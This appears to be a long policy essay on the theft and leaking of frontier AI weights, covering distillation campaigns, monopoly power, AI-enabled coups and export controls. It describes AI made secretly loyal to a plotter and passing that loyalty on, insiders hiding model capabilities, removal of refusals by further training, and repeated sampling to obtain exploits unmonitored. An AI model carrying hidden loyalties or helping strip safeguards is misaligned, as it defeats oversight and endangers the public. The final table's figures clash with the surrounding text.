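In the 2024 interview *Sella Nevo on who's trying to steal frontier AI models*, Nevo suggested that stealing a model might put an attacker years ahead of where it would otherwise be. The recent measurements suggest that the gain for most purposes is months, because any government can download an open-weight model that is only slightly behind. The availability of these models also reduces what a thief could charge for a copy. Banerjee imagines that another state might pay more than $100 million for one, but doubts that it would be worth much when open-weight models are only a couple of months behind.

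The estimate of a few months assumes that other companies keep publishing strong models and that the thief steals only once. A spy who keeps access to the owner's network can take each new model as it appears. The SolarWinds intruders went unnoticed for longer than any of these gaps. But Banerjee points out that a company that discovers a theft would probably tighten its security, so the attacker may get only one chance.

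Nevo worries most about someone using a stolen model to do something terrible. A model that can help with that remains dangerous even after its developer releases a better one.

### A model that can build its successor

A model that could automate AI research would be the main exception to this loss of value. Banerjee gives a hypothetical example in which OpenAI uses an unreleased model that makes its research five times faster. If a country stole this model, its copy would still become outdated, but the country could use it to speed up its own research and train a better model. The thief would also need less of the know-how that the weights don't contain, because the model could rediscover some of it.

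Suppose a rival is six months behind OpenAI when OpenAI starts to use this model. Over the next year, OpenAI does five years' worth of research at the old pace, while the rival does one. The rival ends the year four and a half years of research behind. If it had stolen the model at the start and could use it just as well, it would have ended the year level. On these assumptions, a theft that first saved the rival six months would have saved it four and a half years by the end of the year. This makes the timing of a theft especially important in a race between two countries.

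A thief probably could not use the model as well as its owner, because AI research needs experiments as well as ideas, and experiments need chips. If experiments limit progress more than ideas do, having more ideas would not speed up research proportionally, and a thief with a fifth of the owner's chips could test only about a fifth as many. More efficient algorithms would let the thief do more with its chips, but the owner would be looking for the same savings with five times the hardware. The thief would still fall behind, though more slowly than if it had stolen nothing.

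## Whether leaks weaken a company's or a country's monopoly

A company that alone holds the best AI model can charge far more than the model costs to run, choose its customers and cut off anyone who breaks its rules. Customers put up with these terms only while nobody else has an equal model. Once the weights leak, other people can run the same model and offer it for little more than the cost of chips and electricity. Prices fall, and customers who dislike the owner's terms can refuse them. The argument for countries is similar. A government can threaten others with a military capability that only it has, but a rival with a copy of the model behind that capability has less reason to give in.

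A copy of the weights is not enough to weaken a monopoly. Prices fall only if several holders compete to sell the model, and a spy agency will not sell it. Customers can keep refusing the owner's terms only while the alternative remains good enough.

### Jeremy Howard's 2023 essay

Howard, a co-founder of the research group fast.ai, gave an early full statement of the argument in July 2023, in response to a proposal to license the development of frontier models. He argued that nobody can guarantee a general-purpose model will never do harm, just as nobody can guarantee it of a computer. A regulator who insists on safety therefore has to keep the model away from the public and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The licensed companies keep the full version and can retrain it, study its internal workings and use it to build the next model faster than outsiders can, so their advantage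 grows.

Howard doubts that those who have the full model could keep it to themselves, because people who want power will get it through bribery, blackmail or theft. He expects theft mostly to add less scrupulous members to the privileged group, not to make everyone equal. His future "haves" are big companies, governments, organised crime, and whoever gets the weights from a friend or a darknet site. Everyone else has only the restricted service. He wants models to be published openly and governments to regulate how people use them.

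In 2023 Howard estimated that any large company could train its own competitive model for about $100 million. The entrepreneur Andy Konwinski, in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, now puts the full cost of a new frontier model in the billions. Far fewer outside companies can afford to train their own than Howard assumed, so more of them need someone else's weights.

### The July 2026 letter and Amodei's reply

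The dispute resumed in July 2026, when the Trump administration was considering action against Chinese open-weight models after the debut of Kimi K3. In the open letter that Microsoft published, the signatories argue that open weights create competition among developers and among sellers of chips, cloud services and applications. They say customers can adapt a model and run it where they like, without being locked in to one supplier. They also argue that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure.

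Many of them would profit from this. Cheap models increase demand for the chips and cloud services that some of them sell. Axios reported that Google and OpenAI, which keep their best models closed, signed after initially abstaining. The White House adviser David Sacks and others accused Anthropic, which did not sign, of using safety to protect its business.

Yet Dario Amodei concedes most of the economic argument. In the reply that Anthropic published, he agrees that open weights widen access, give customers more control and strengthen competition "at least for some use cases". He also accepts that a ban on Chinese models would shield American companies, including his own. He disputes the claims that open weights make safeguards easier to develop and that wide access helps defenders more than attackers. He thinks publishing weights is irrelevant to his greatest fear, an authoritarian state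 with the strongest AI, because the most dangerous model might be one that a state trains in secret and gives only to its army and security services.

Howard and the letter's signatories were defending deliberate release. Much less of their case applies to theft.

| Benefit claimed for open weights | After a public leak | After a secret theft |
|---|---|---|
| Lower prices | Some, but law-abiding companies will hesitate to sell the model | None |
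| Customers can leave their supplier | Hobbyists and researchers can, most businesses can't | No |
| More people build on the model | Yes, mostly outside commerce | Only the thief |
| Outsiders can examine it for flaws | Yes | No |
| Other countries can do without the owner | Any country with enough chips | The thief's country |

The legal problem matters because most of a monopolist's revenue comes from businesses. A bank can build on Kimi K3 under the model's licence, but if it built on stolen weights, the owner could sue it and reputable cloud companies would probably refuse to host the weights.

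### The LLaMA leak of March 2023

LLaMA is the best test of a public leak so far. Meta had trained it in four sizes, from 7 billion to 65 billion parameters, and reported that even the 13-billion version beat OpenAI's older GPT-3 on most tests. But Stella Biderman, of the open research group EleutherAI, told Computing that most people lacked the hardware to run the largest version (*Meta's large language model LLaMA leaks online*).

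Programmers removed much of that obstacle within about a week. Georgi Gerganov released llama.cpp, a program that ran compressed versions of the model on an ordinary laptop. In mid-March a Stanford group published Alpaca, which it had made for less than $600 by training the smallest LLaMA on 52,000 examples written by an OpenAI model. Vicuna, a stronger chatbot from another academic group, followed at the end of the month. Meta had meant to approve academics like these, so some of this work would probably have happened without the leak, but the leak let far more people try the results at home.

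Meta defended its release of LLaMA as a balance between responsibility and openness, and went on sharing the model with approved researchers. In June, Senators Hawley and Blumenthal asked Mark Zuckerberg how Meta had assessed the risks and what it would change now that anyone could use the model. Their letter, published by the U.S. Senate (2023), listed spam, fraud, malware, privacy violations and harassment as likely misuses. Zuckerberg declined to comment to VentureBeat, but reaffirmed Meta's commitment to open science. In July, Meta released Llama 2 with a licence that let all but the very largest companies use it commercially. It is hard to know whether the leak pushed Meta towards this, since the company already favoured openness.

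The leak moved little power away from the largest developers. LLaMA was not the leading model, and OpenAI released the much stronger GPT-4 less than two weeks later. Howard wrote that July that the best open models matched the cheaper, second-tier commercial models but not GPT-4 or Claude. Hobbyists and academics gained a good base to build on, but only a few companies could train a better model. Meta, itself one of the largest developers, arguably gained too, because thousands of programmers had learned to write software for its model.

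### Distillation and the American lead

Distillation is a better test of what copying does to a lead at the frontier, because rivals have used it on the best models for about two years. In *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (September 2026), the American agencies NSA, CISA and FBI accuse DeepSeek, Moonshot AI, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI of extracting billions of tokens from Claude, GPT, Gemini and Grok since at least late 2024. According to the agencies, the companies bought premium subscriptions in bulk, shared them among developers, and sent requests through unofficial resellers known as "transfer stations" to get round geographic restrictions. The agencies call distillation the core of these companies' strategy and think it made their development much faster and cheaper.

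The US advisory describes the Chinese government as "likely" aware of the campaigns but, as The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms* notes, does not claim that it directed them. None of the six companies responded to requests for comment. China's Commerce Ministry responded in a statement, translated in Sinocism's *Ministry of Commerce spokesperson responds to US cybersecurity advisory* (2026). The ministry said the charge had no basis in fact or law, called distillation common practice, and pointed out that American companies distil Chinese models too. It accused the United States of seeking a monopoly on computing power and of reserving AI for a handful of companies. In July, the ministry had flatly denied an earlier accusation of distillation involving Kimi K3 while defending the practice as widespread, as CSET's *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers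 Reporter’s Question* observes.

The evidence about Kimi K3 is disputed. The agencies say that Moonshot AI trained it on a significant amount of data from Anthropic's Claude Fable 5. Fable became public on 1 July, and K3 came out two weeks later. Shen (2026), in *AI experts blast US claims of ‘IP theft’ by Moonshot’s Kimi K3*, quotes a Moonshot employee, Randy Xian, who replied sarcastically that the company must have trained a new frontier model in 15 days. The timing is a fair objection to any claim that K3 is mostly a copy of Fable. But the agencies also list several older Claude and GPT models as sources, and developers often add another model's answers late in training. The agencies weaken their own account by listing GPT-5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, months after both had first appeared, so its answers could only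 have gone into later versions.

In February 2026, Anthropic reported that DeepSeek, Moonshot AI and MiniMax had held over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. Nathan Lambert, who trains open models, examined the figures in Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?*. MiniMax accounted for 13 million of the exchanges and Moonshot AI for 3.4 million. DeepSeek, whose R1 had alarmed investors a year earlier, accounted for about 150,000, which Lambert considers negligible. He estimates that the other two collected 150 billion to 400 billion tokens, enough to meaningfully improve the later stages of a model's training, but he does not think distillation was crucial to these companies' abilities. The figures include only the exchanges Anthropic detected on its own models.

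Lambert's main reason is that the best models now learn much of their skill through reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks many times and developers reward the attempts that succeed. The model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers are no substitute. Beren (2026), in *Distillation Aint What It Used To Be*, makes the same point from experience at Zyphra, a developer that also distils other models. Copied answers mostly provide a starting point, and the large gains come afterwards.

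According to Epoch AI's *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI (the company behind Z.AI) combined. Epoch AI guesses, from patchy evidence, that distillation makes a follower's compute go several times further, but not ten times. If the factor were four, a tenfold disadvantage would shrink to two and a half. The savings can be much larger for a narrow skill such as school mathematics, but they are smaller when the new model is much smaller than the one it imitates. For example, DeepSeek's R1 scored 71.5 per cent on a test of graduate-level science, while versions distilled from it scored 62.1 per cent at 32 billion parameters and 33.8 per cent at 1.5 billion.

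The American lead has shrunk from as much as five years to a few months, according to the German broadcaster DW. Distillation can explain only part of that, since Chinese companies also did original research and obtained restricted chips. Amodei thinks distillation can bring China to within a few months of the frontier, but not level with it. The Associated Press (2026) quoted the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, as saying that the Chinese "can never get ahead of us" by distilling. That goes too far, because a follower that saves money by copying can spend it on its own research. Lambert notes that Anthropic's best model was for a time a smaller Claude, which he believes the company had distilled from a larger one.

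Customers gained more clearly. According to Fortune (2026), Kimi K3 cost $15 per million tokens of output when it appeared, against $50 for Claude Fable. Z.AI's GLM-5.2 cost $4.40 and DeepSeek V4 cost $0.87. At one point that month, Chinese companies had made the five most-used models on OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose between models, according to another report in Fortune (2026). The American coding company Cursor had built one of its models on Kimi. Michele Catasta, president of Replit, another coding company, told Fortune (2026) that Chinese models could "apply some price pressure" and that everyone would welcome it. Customers gained only because the Chinese companies published their models or sold access to them, which an intelligence service would not have done.

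Investors treated Kimi K3 as a threat to other challengers as well as to the leaders. Fortune (2026) reported that shares in SoftBank, which traders often use as a stand-in for OpenAI, fell by 9 per cent, while those of Z.AI, a rival Chinese developer, fell by almost 30 per cent. A cheap model close to the frontier can hurt other challengers more than the leader. If it drives those challengers out of business, customers may have fewer suppliers.

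### Soviet atomic espionage

The closest historical case of a theft meant to break a monopoly is the Soviet theft of American atomic secrets. Theodore Hall, a physicist at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs, began giving Soviet intelligence information about the plutonium bomb in late 1944, when he was 19. In a statement published in 1997, he said he had feared what an American monopoly on atomic weapons might lead to if a depression followed the war. He also suggested that without a Soviet bomb the United States might have used atomic weapons on China around 1950. If he had helped to prevent that, he said, he accepted the charge that he had changed the course of history.

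Klaus Fuchs, another physicist at Los Alamos, gave Moscow a much fuller description of the bomb, and Hall's reports helped to confirm it. The first Soviet bomb, tested in August 1949, was essentially a copy of the American design. Historians generally think that espionage saved the Soviet Union one to three years. David Holloway, in *Stalin and the Bomb* (1994), judges that Soviet scientists could have built a bomb by 1951 or 1952 without espionage. They tested a lighter and more powerful design of their own in 1951. Their main constraint was a shortage of uranium and plutonium, which spies could not supply.

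Hall got his wish in a narrow sense, because the American monopoly lasted four years when it might have lasted six or seven. But the secrets went to one government, which kept them to itself and had the mines, reactors and labour (much of it forced) to use them. When the arms race peaked in 1986, the United States and the Soviet Union held nearly all of the world's roughly 70,000 nuclear warheads. Smaller countries gained little independence from either, and the people of Eastern Europe lived under a government that now had the bomb.

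It is unclear how much the American monopoly on nuclear weapons let the United States dictate to other countries. In 1946 the Soviet Union rejected an American plan for international control of atomic energy, and in 1948 it blockaded West Berlin, a year before it had a bomb. The American stockpile was small, and Stalin doubted that the United States would use it. A monopoly on a weapon brings less obedience than one might expect if using the weapon would have serious consequences for the holder. A monopoly on AI might be easier to exploit, because its holder could use the AI for spying, hacking or trade without starting a war.

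The comparison with AI is imperfect in two further ways. Stolen weights are easier to use, because the thief has a working model and needs only the chips to run it, whereas Fuchs and Hall stole a method for making a bomb. But stolen weights also lose their value sooner. A bomb built to the 1945 design could still destroy a city decades later, so the Soviet Union could deter an attack without matching each American improvement, whereas a stolen model starts to fall behind within months. If a country's safety came to depend on having AI about as good as its rival's, a single theft would protect it only briefly.

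### The capacity to build the next model

The main objection to the anti-monopoly argument is that a leak takes away only the profit on the current model. Suppose a developer earns $500 million a month above its costs from a model that nobody can match, and rivals need six months to catch up, so the advantage is worth $3 billion. If the weights become public after one month and competition immediately eliminates that profit, the developer keeps only $500 million. But it still has the chips, researchers, unpublished methods and customers it needs to train the next model, which the people who downloaded the old one can't do. Konwinski, who wants power over AI spread more widely, asks for a publicly supported research commons with its own large supply of compute, because the universities behind many of the original breakthroughs can no longer work at the frontier.

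Defenders of the argument can reply that leaks can happen more than once. If every model leaked a month after release, the developer in this example would lose five-sixths of its extra profit on each generation. It would have less money for chips, so its lead in compute might shrink as well. It might also respond by investing less or by hurrying. Epoch AI stresses that a new method narrows the gap only if it helps the followers more than the leader. Published research can help the leader too, but the owner of a leaked model learns nothing from the leak, so all the benefit goes to others.

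The record of distillation supports this reply up to a point. After almost two years of repeated copying, the leading American companies have kept their lead but have been unable to extend it much beyond a few months. Copying seems to limit a lead without ending it, although nobody can say how large the lead would be if the copying stopped. A thief who took the weights of every new model would do better than a distiller, but would have to get past the owner's security each time.

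Owners can also respond by reserving their strongest models for themselves and a few selected customers, which Epoch AI expects would make distillation much harder. Anthropic already does something similar with its cybersecurity models, though mainly to prevent misuse. The Next Web reports that vetted organisations get early access to these models to find and fix security flaws, but don't receive the weights.

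Measures against copying can affect ordinary customers too. Konwinski recounts that Anthropic adopted a policy of silently worsening some answers for users who appeared to be training competing systems, and dropped it after researchers protested. The three US agencies have since recommended that companies subtly alter their answers to suspected distillers. As The Next Web points out, a customer whom a company wrongly suspects would get worse answers and have no way of knowing. Fear of copying can therefore increase a company's power over its customers even while actual copying reduces its profits.

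### How to tell whether a monopoly has weakened

Prices are the easiest sign of a weakened monopoly to check, but they are misleading unless compared with the trend. The price of AI of a given ability already falls so quickly that a halving in the three months after a leak would not be unusual. A better sign is a sudden cut in the price of the owner's model. If Claude Fable can keep selling at more than three times the price of Kimi K3, many buyers evidently don't consider the two equivalent. Prices per token are also only a rough guide, because one model may need many more tokens than another for the same task.

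After a public leak, dozens of companies or volunteers may run the same model, and this competition lowers its price. Competition the following year depends on how many independent developers could train a comparable successor. LLaMA greatly increased the number of people running a good model in 2023 but added few, if any, developers who could compete with OpenAI. Popularity on a single marketplace such as OpenRouter is weak evidence of either number. Epoch AI notes that most people who use Claude don't reach it through OpenRouter.

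For countries, the equivalent measure is the lead. The newsletter writer scaling01, in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, distinguishes how long ago the leader had the follower's present ability from how long the follower will need to reach the leader's. Most published figures give the first gap, because it can be measured, while the second requires a forecast. A theft could cut the first gap to zero overnight, but a thief that lacked the compute to go further might still need a year to match the owner's next model.

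The most direct test of whether a monopoly has weakened is whether anyone has refused the owner's terms and managed without its model. For example, a customer might respond to a price rise or a new restriction by moving its work to another supplier without losing much quality, or a state might reject a demand even though the other side could cut off its access to AI. A government that runs Kimi K3 in its own data centres can keep using it whatever Washington or Beijing decides, but it will get the next version only if Moonshot AI publishes that too.

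## Whether leaks protect a country from authoritarian capture

A government with its own copy of a good model depends less on foreign suppliers. Its citizens may be no freer, and they could be worse off if the government uses the model to watch them. Whether leaked weights would help them depends on how AI would let someone seize power.

### How AI could help someone take over a country

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025) gives the fullest account of the danger. It considers AI that outperforms the best human experts at tasks such as hacking, weapons design and political strategy. Today, even dictators need soldiers and civil servants, who can refuse an order. The paper describes three risk factors that could remove this check.

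One route to authoritarian capture is AI that is openly loyal to a single leader. A head of state could openly replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey no one else, because an army that follows its commander-in-chief sounds normal. In the AXRP podcast interview *Tom Davidson on AI-enabled Coups*, Davidson said that current American law might allow this.

Another route to capture is secret loyalty. The head of an AI company could tell the systems that do its research to make the next generation of models secretly loyal to him. Those models could pass the loyalty on to the systems they design, and the army could eventually use some of those systems.

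The last is exclusive access, where a few executives or officials could keep for themselves AI that is much better than anyone else's. Companies already use new models internally for months before releasing them, and if AI greatly speeds up AI research, a lead of a few months could become an enormous gap in capability. The people with access might also hide how capable their models are.

Leaked weights weaken exclusive access by giving someone else the same model, but they don't directly change whose orders a military drone follows. Davidson thinks military AI loyal to a plotter could be enough for a coup, even without brilliant strategic advice. He is much less sure that exclusive access alone would be enough, and expects a plotter to use it mainly to get loyal systems installed. A leak would therefore help most before those systems are installed.

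A leak could also help expose a model's secret loyalty. Davidson imagines someone inventing a better test five years after a model was trained and trying it on the stored weights. A plotter would want to lock those weights away, but could not lock away copies that strangers had downloaded. The testers would still have to show that their copy matched the model in use. If they missed the loyalty, the leak could do harm, because opponents who relied on the copy would be taking advice from a model that secretly served the plotter. Davidson suggests having AI from two separate companies check each other, since two copies of one model would share the same hidden loyalty.

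Davidson and colleagues describe several routes to power, and a leaked copy would matter more for some than for others.

| Route to power | What a leaked copy could change |
|---|---|
| Military AI openly obeys one leader | Almost nothing, since outsiders can't install their own AI on the army's machines |
| Military AI is secretly loyal to someone | Testers might discover the loyalty |
| A plotter hacks the army's AI systems | Defenders with a copy might find and repair the flaws first |
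| A plotter secretly builds a robot army | Others could design similar weapons, but would still need factories |
| An elected leader gradually removes legal checks | Opponents could get equally good legal and political advice |

Nobody has tried an AI-enabled coup, so the case rests on argument and invented scenarios, with some support from the history of ordinary coups. Davidson told AXRP that the chance of one in the United States is about 10 per cent, but called the number "very made up". OpenAI's "Critical" rating for Astra suggests that the necessary hacking ability is arriving first, while armies still depend on human soldiers.

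### Who gets the copy

The most likely thief is a foreign intelligence service, and the stolen copy might protect that service's country. Davidson and colleagues fear that whoever seized power in the leading AI country could dominate the rest of the world. Even without a war, a dictator there could make the country's AI companies charge foreigners extortionate prices, which competition between the companies now keeps down. A rival country with the same model and enough chips could resist both military and economic pressure.

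The citizens of the captured country would gain nothing directly. The rival might give the opposition a copy for its own purposes, but the regime could then call its opponents foreign agents. The theft might also make a coup at home easier. A government alarmed by espionage could merge its AI companies into a single, better-protected project. Davidson and his co-authors think such a project would greatly increase the risk of a coup, because no independent company would still have the skill to audit its models. They also warn that fear of war could lead armies to deploy AI before anyone has checked it properly.

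Copies would be more useful to courts, legislatures and journalists. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote the report, told the podcast host Qureshi that checks and balances evolved over centuries to work at human speed and may not hold against vast AI workforces. She wants these institutions, not only the executive, to have frontier AI. A parliament might use it to review hundreds of pages of emergency decrees overnight, and a newspaper might use it to trace who was winning government contracts.

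Theft is a poor way to supply courts and newspapers with frontier AI, because they wouldn't steal the weights themselves. They would have to wait for a public leak, and many would then hesitate to use stolen property, especially if a hostile executive could prosecute them for it. They would also need hardware that the police could not seize, and enough of it to counter a leader who runs thousands of copies of the model.

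An equally good model would not give outsiders the government's authority. Davidson points out that if a ministry runs on AI, an outsider's AI can analyse the ministry's work and make recommendations, but has no legal power to act in its place. A leaked copy is therefore most useful while people still hold the important posts and can act on a warning.

Hadshar thinks power could become extremely concentrated even without a coup. In her example, the United States still holds elections, and candidates compete to offer the most generous handouts to people who no longer have jobs, but a small group of oligarchs decides foreign policy and shapes what everyone reads. Citizens have lost their influence because the economy no longer needs their work, so they can't threaten to withhold it. A leaked model would not restore that influence. The oligarchs could still use their money to run millions of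 AI workers, which is why Hadshar also wants computing power to be more widely distributed.

If an authoritarian government steals the weights, its own citizens are likely to suffer. Davidson and colleagues list surveillance, censorship, propaganda and the targeting of opponents among the uses of loyal AI. Governments often have legal powers that they rarely use because they lack the staff, and AI could do that work. A company that sold its model to such a government could build in limits on these uses, but a thief can remove those limits with further training. Davidson considers China and Russia especially vulnerable to this kind of entrenchment because their leaders already hold so much power.

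The extra harm from one theft may be small, though. Davidson himself thinks refusing to sell AI to autocracies only delays them, since China will eventually develop and sell its own. Open-weight models are also probably good enough to sort intercepted messages. The theft would matter more if the stolen model could do something no open-weight model could, such as find ways into the phones of exiled dissidents.

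### Security against the people in charge

RAND's security levels mainly cover theft of model weights. Davidson told AXRP that preventing coups also requires stopping people from changing the weights. An intruder, or a company's own chief executive, could give a model a secret loyalty without copying its weights.

A plotter might also want a version of the model without safeguards. Some employees work with versions that refuse very little, and these might help plan a coup when the public version would not. Davidson and colleagues think the greatest threat comes from insiders, above all senior executives, who may already have access or be able to demand it. They conclude that security has to constrain even the most senior people in the company.

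Several of the proposals would make secret work difficult. Staff could use unguarded models only through a system that records every request, or only after several people had approved the use. Separate teams would handle different stages of training, and more than one person would review all the code. The company would also calculate a digital fingerprint of the weights as soon as training ended and keep it in several places. If anyone later altered the model, it would no longer match the fingerprint.

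Without such controls, an executive could copy a model to private machines and use it without leaving a record. The same weakness might let a worried employee copy the weights and post them online, but the executive would benefit more from it, with chips, staff and time available. The employee would have to move a very large file and would face a good chance of going to prison. An employee who wanted to expose a plot would usually do better to leak training records or internal messages, which are much smaller and easier for a journalist to understand. Davidson and his co-authors recommend secure reporting channels and legal protection for such employees.

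Security that restricts everyone except the chief executive is the most dangerous arrangement. Suppose a company raises its security level from SL2 to SL4 but lets its chief executive bypass the controls. Foreign spies and ordinary employees would find it much harder to take a copy, so the chief executive's exclusive access would be more secure. A high security level is a reason to worry less about a coup only if the controls also apply to the people who set them.

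Leaked weights have one advantage over all these safeguards because a leader can't undo the leak. Davidson and colleagues admit that a powerful leader could remove many of their protections on the way to seizing power. A president can dismiss an auditor or pressure a company into switching off its records. They reply that many plotters are opportunists who would try only if they had an easy chance. Safeguards that a determined leader could remove might still stop most of them.

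### Whether the copy would come in time

Military coups can be over in a day. On 1 February 2021, Myanmar's army detained the country's elected leaders before dawn, disrupted phone and internet connections, and declared a state of emergency that morning. Speed matters because of how soldiers decide whom to obey. Davidson draws on *Seizing Power*, by the political scientist Naunihal Singh, which argues that most soldiers want to avoid a bloodbath and end up on the winning side. The plotters therefore seize a few important buildings and a radio station and announce that they have won. If nobody contradicts them, other units conclude that everyone else has accepted the coup.

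Davidson says a tenth of the army can be enough to carry out a coup, and he thinks the same could be true of military AI. If 10 per cent of the systems obeyed the plotters and the rest were designed to do nothing in a constitutional crisis, nobody would resist the coup.

Weights that leaked on the morning of such a coup would come too late to help stop it. A file the size of Kimi K3's takes hours to download on a fast connection, and the plotters might shut off the internet. Someone would then have to find a suitable server, get the model working and decide what to ask it. In 2023, programmers needed about a week to get LLaMA running on laptops, without anyone trying to arrest them. On the first day of the coup, a general who could broadcast that the army had not joined it would help more than any model.

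Elected leaders who dismantle the checks on their own power usually take longer. Hitler became chancellor of Germany on 30 January 1933, and parliament gave him the power to make laws without it on 23 March, less than eight weeks later. In Venezuela, Davidson's main example, the process took many years, with long struggles between the president and his opponents. A process that long leaves time to set up a leaked model and learn to use it, but by the second year the copy would be out of date and the leader might have moved on to a stronger model.

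A single leak is thus most likely to help if it happens shortly before the decisive weeks and reaches people who are ready for it. Neither a foreign spy nor an angry employee is likely to time it that way. AI may also speed up the slower kind of takeover, since a leader with millions of AI workers would not have to wait for officials to draft decrees or lawyers to find loopholes.

### Claude Mythos and the order of June 2026

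Two events in 2026 gave a small number of people unusual control over who could use frontier AI. Both are useful for considering what a leak would have changed, though neither was a coup.

In April, Anthropic (2026) announced Project Glasswing, which gave selected organisations early access to Claude Mythos Preview so that they could secure important software. The launch partners included Apple, Google, Microsoft and JPMorganChase. According to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026), about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 serious security flaws by June, when the company began adding about 150 more organisations. It later set up three levels of access that security teams can apply for.

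The forum post *How should we update on AI-enabled coups post-Mythos?* distinguishes the risk posed by the model's capabilities from the risk posed by who controls access to it. Stimson Center's *We Can’t Let the Mythos Moment Consolidate AI Power* objects that such restrictions on access concentrate power in a few Silicon Valley companies, while protecting society from hackers remains underfunded. But the arrangement is close to what Davidson and colleagues had recommended a year earlier. They wanted defenders of critical systems to get strong hacking models first, with several parties monitoring how they used them.

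If someone had posted Mythos Preview online in April, Anthropic would have lost its power to choose who could use the model. Anyone with a suitable server, including criminals, could have run it before Anthropic's partners had repaired the flaws they were finding. Courts and opposition parties would have gained little beyond a better way to check their own phones and computers. If an intelligence service had secretly stolen the model instead, Anthropic would still have controlled everyone else's access.

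The other event began on 12 June, when the US Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use two newer models, Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order covered Anthropic's foreign employees in the United States, according to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). The company could not block only foreign users at short notice, so it switched both models off for everyone. The order reportedly followed a warning that researchers had found a way past the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.

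The government did not publish the order or its reasons. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* called the order's breadth unprecedented and noted that some people suspected the government of targeting Anthropic, which the Department of War had designated a supply-chain risk in February. The legal basis was also new, because the Commerce Department had held for years that using software remotely was not an export. One of Anthropic's customers sued to overturn the order.

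On 26 June, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick allowed "certain trusted partners" to use Mythos 5 again. They reportedly included more than 100 companies and institutions (Fatimah, 2026, *US allows partial release of Anthropic's Mythos AI model*), among them government agencies (Washington Examiner, 2026, *US releases Anthropic’s Mythos model to companies and agencies after block*). The same day, OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a short list of government-approved partners, according to Semafor's *US releases powerful Anthropic model Mythos to some US companies*.

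The government lifted the remaining restrictions at the end of the month. Lutnick's explanation was that officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure Fable's "alignment" with American interests (Bove, 2026). In return, Anthropic agreed to look for security risks, report malicious activity, and cooperate with the government on protocols for these and future models, DW reported. Lutnick kept the right to reimpose the controls.

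For almost three weeks, officials could decide who used two of the world's best models, and they needed only an unpublished letter to gain that power. An aspiring autocrat could use the same method to reserve the best AI for friendly companies and agencies. In this case the government had a plausible security reason and gave up the power after negotiations, but the method doesn't require officials to have such a reason or to give the power up.

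A public leak before 12 June would have weakened this power considerably. The government could still have ordered Anthropic to switch off its own service, but anyone already running the weights could have continued. That might have included foreign governments, researchers and opposition groups, so control would have spread to more people. Most American businesses would have lost access anyway, because they would have avoided stolen weights. The danger the government feared would also have become permanent, because anyone with the weights could have removed the safeguards on the models' hacking abilities.

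A foreign intelligence service that had secretly stolen the weights could have used both models throughout the shutdown, while Anthropic's customers had neither. The theft would have moved some control abroad without giving Americans any more protection from their own government.

Customers already had some protection from lawful alternatives. They could switch to other companies' models during the shutdown, although the list of approved users for GPT-5.6 suggests that the government could have restricted those too. From July, a newspaper or opposition party could also legally run Kimi K3 for most research and analysis, though it would have been a poorer substitute for Mythos 5 in hacking.

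## What criminals, terrorists and rogue states gain

A criminal would want a stolen copy of Mythos 5 for the same hacking ability that worried the US government. The copy would be no more capable than the original, but a thief could run it without the owner's controls.

### Why a loose copy is more dangerous than a service

A company that sells access to a model trains it to refuse dangerous requests and uses separate programs to filter questions and answers. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains why these protections fail once strangers hold the weights. Anyone running the model can switch off the filters. The refusals are part of the weights, but further training removes them, and people have already shared thousands of text models altered in this way. Casper and colleagues conclude that enough training can undo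 any model's safeguards, so developers can only hope to make the work tedious.

The holder of a stolen or leaked copy can also keep trying, because nobody monitors a model running on a private server. If a model produces a working attack once in every 100 attempts, someone who makes 300 attempts has a 95 per cent chance of getting at least one. A commercial service might well close an account that made 300 suspicious requests.

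The owner also cannot correct mistakes in copies of a model that other people hold. In April 2025, OpenAI withdrew an update to its GPT-4o model after outside testers found that it flattered users excessively and encouraged self-harm. Casper and colleagues point out that the company could not have done this with gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model with over three million downloads a month. Legal terms are a weak substitute for the ability to withdraw a model. *Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) cites allegations that people used Meta's open models for Chinese military purposes, which the licence forbade.

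In one respect, stealing a closed model is worse than publishing an equally capable one. Developers have more reason to try to remove dangerous knowledge from a model they plan to publish than from one they protect with filters and customer checks. According to Axios' *OpenAI gets cautious as Anthropic courts customers ahead of IPOs* (2026), OpenAI planned to release Astra broadly but to reserve its strongest hacking abilities for trusted testers at first. If OpenAI restricts only customers' access and leaves those abilities in the weights, a thief would get them in full.

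A shortage of chips does little to prevent some of the worst harms. A police state that wants to read everyone's messages has to run its model constantly, but a criminal group may need only one exploit (a program that takes advantage of a software flaw), and a terrorist may need only one workable recipe. Once a model has produced either, people can copy and use it without the model. At Kimi K3's price of $15 per million tokens, an exploit that took 100 million tokens of trial and error would cost $1,500.

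### Hacking with free models and with stolen ones

A criminal doesn't need a stolen model if a free one is good enough. Moonshot AI published unusually direct evidence on this when it released Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026. The company had noticed that its models got better at hacking with more training, and traced this to security material in the training data and security exercises in the later training. It removed both before the release but kept the general programming tasks.

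*Kimi K3.1 Pro* (Maier, 2026) describes how the company measured the effect. The company gave the model the source code of software such as the Linux kernel, a working copy of the program and a short hint about a recently disclosed flaw. The model had three attempts to make the program run code of the attacker's choice, with the usual protections switched on. *Moonshot releases Kimi K3.1 Pro and says it cut its hacking skills* (Constantin, 2026) reports the scores.

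| Model | Exploit tasks solved |
|---|---|
| Kimi K3, released in July 2026 | 33.3% |
| Kimi K3.1 Pro, as released | 81.0% |
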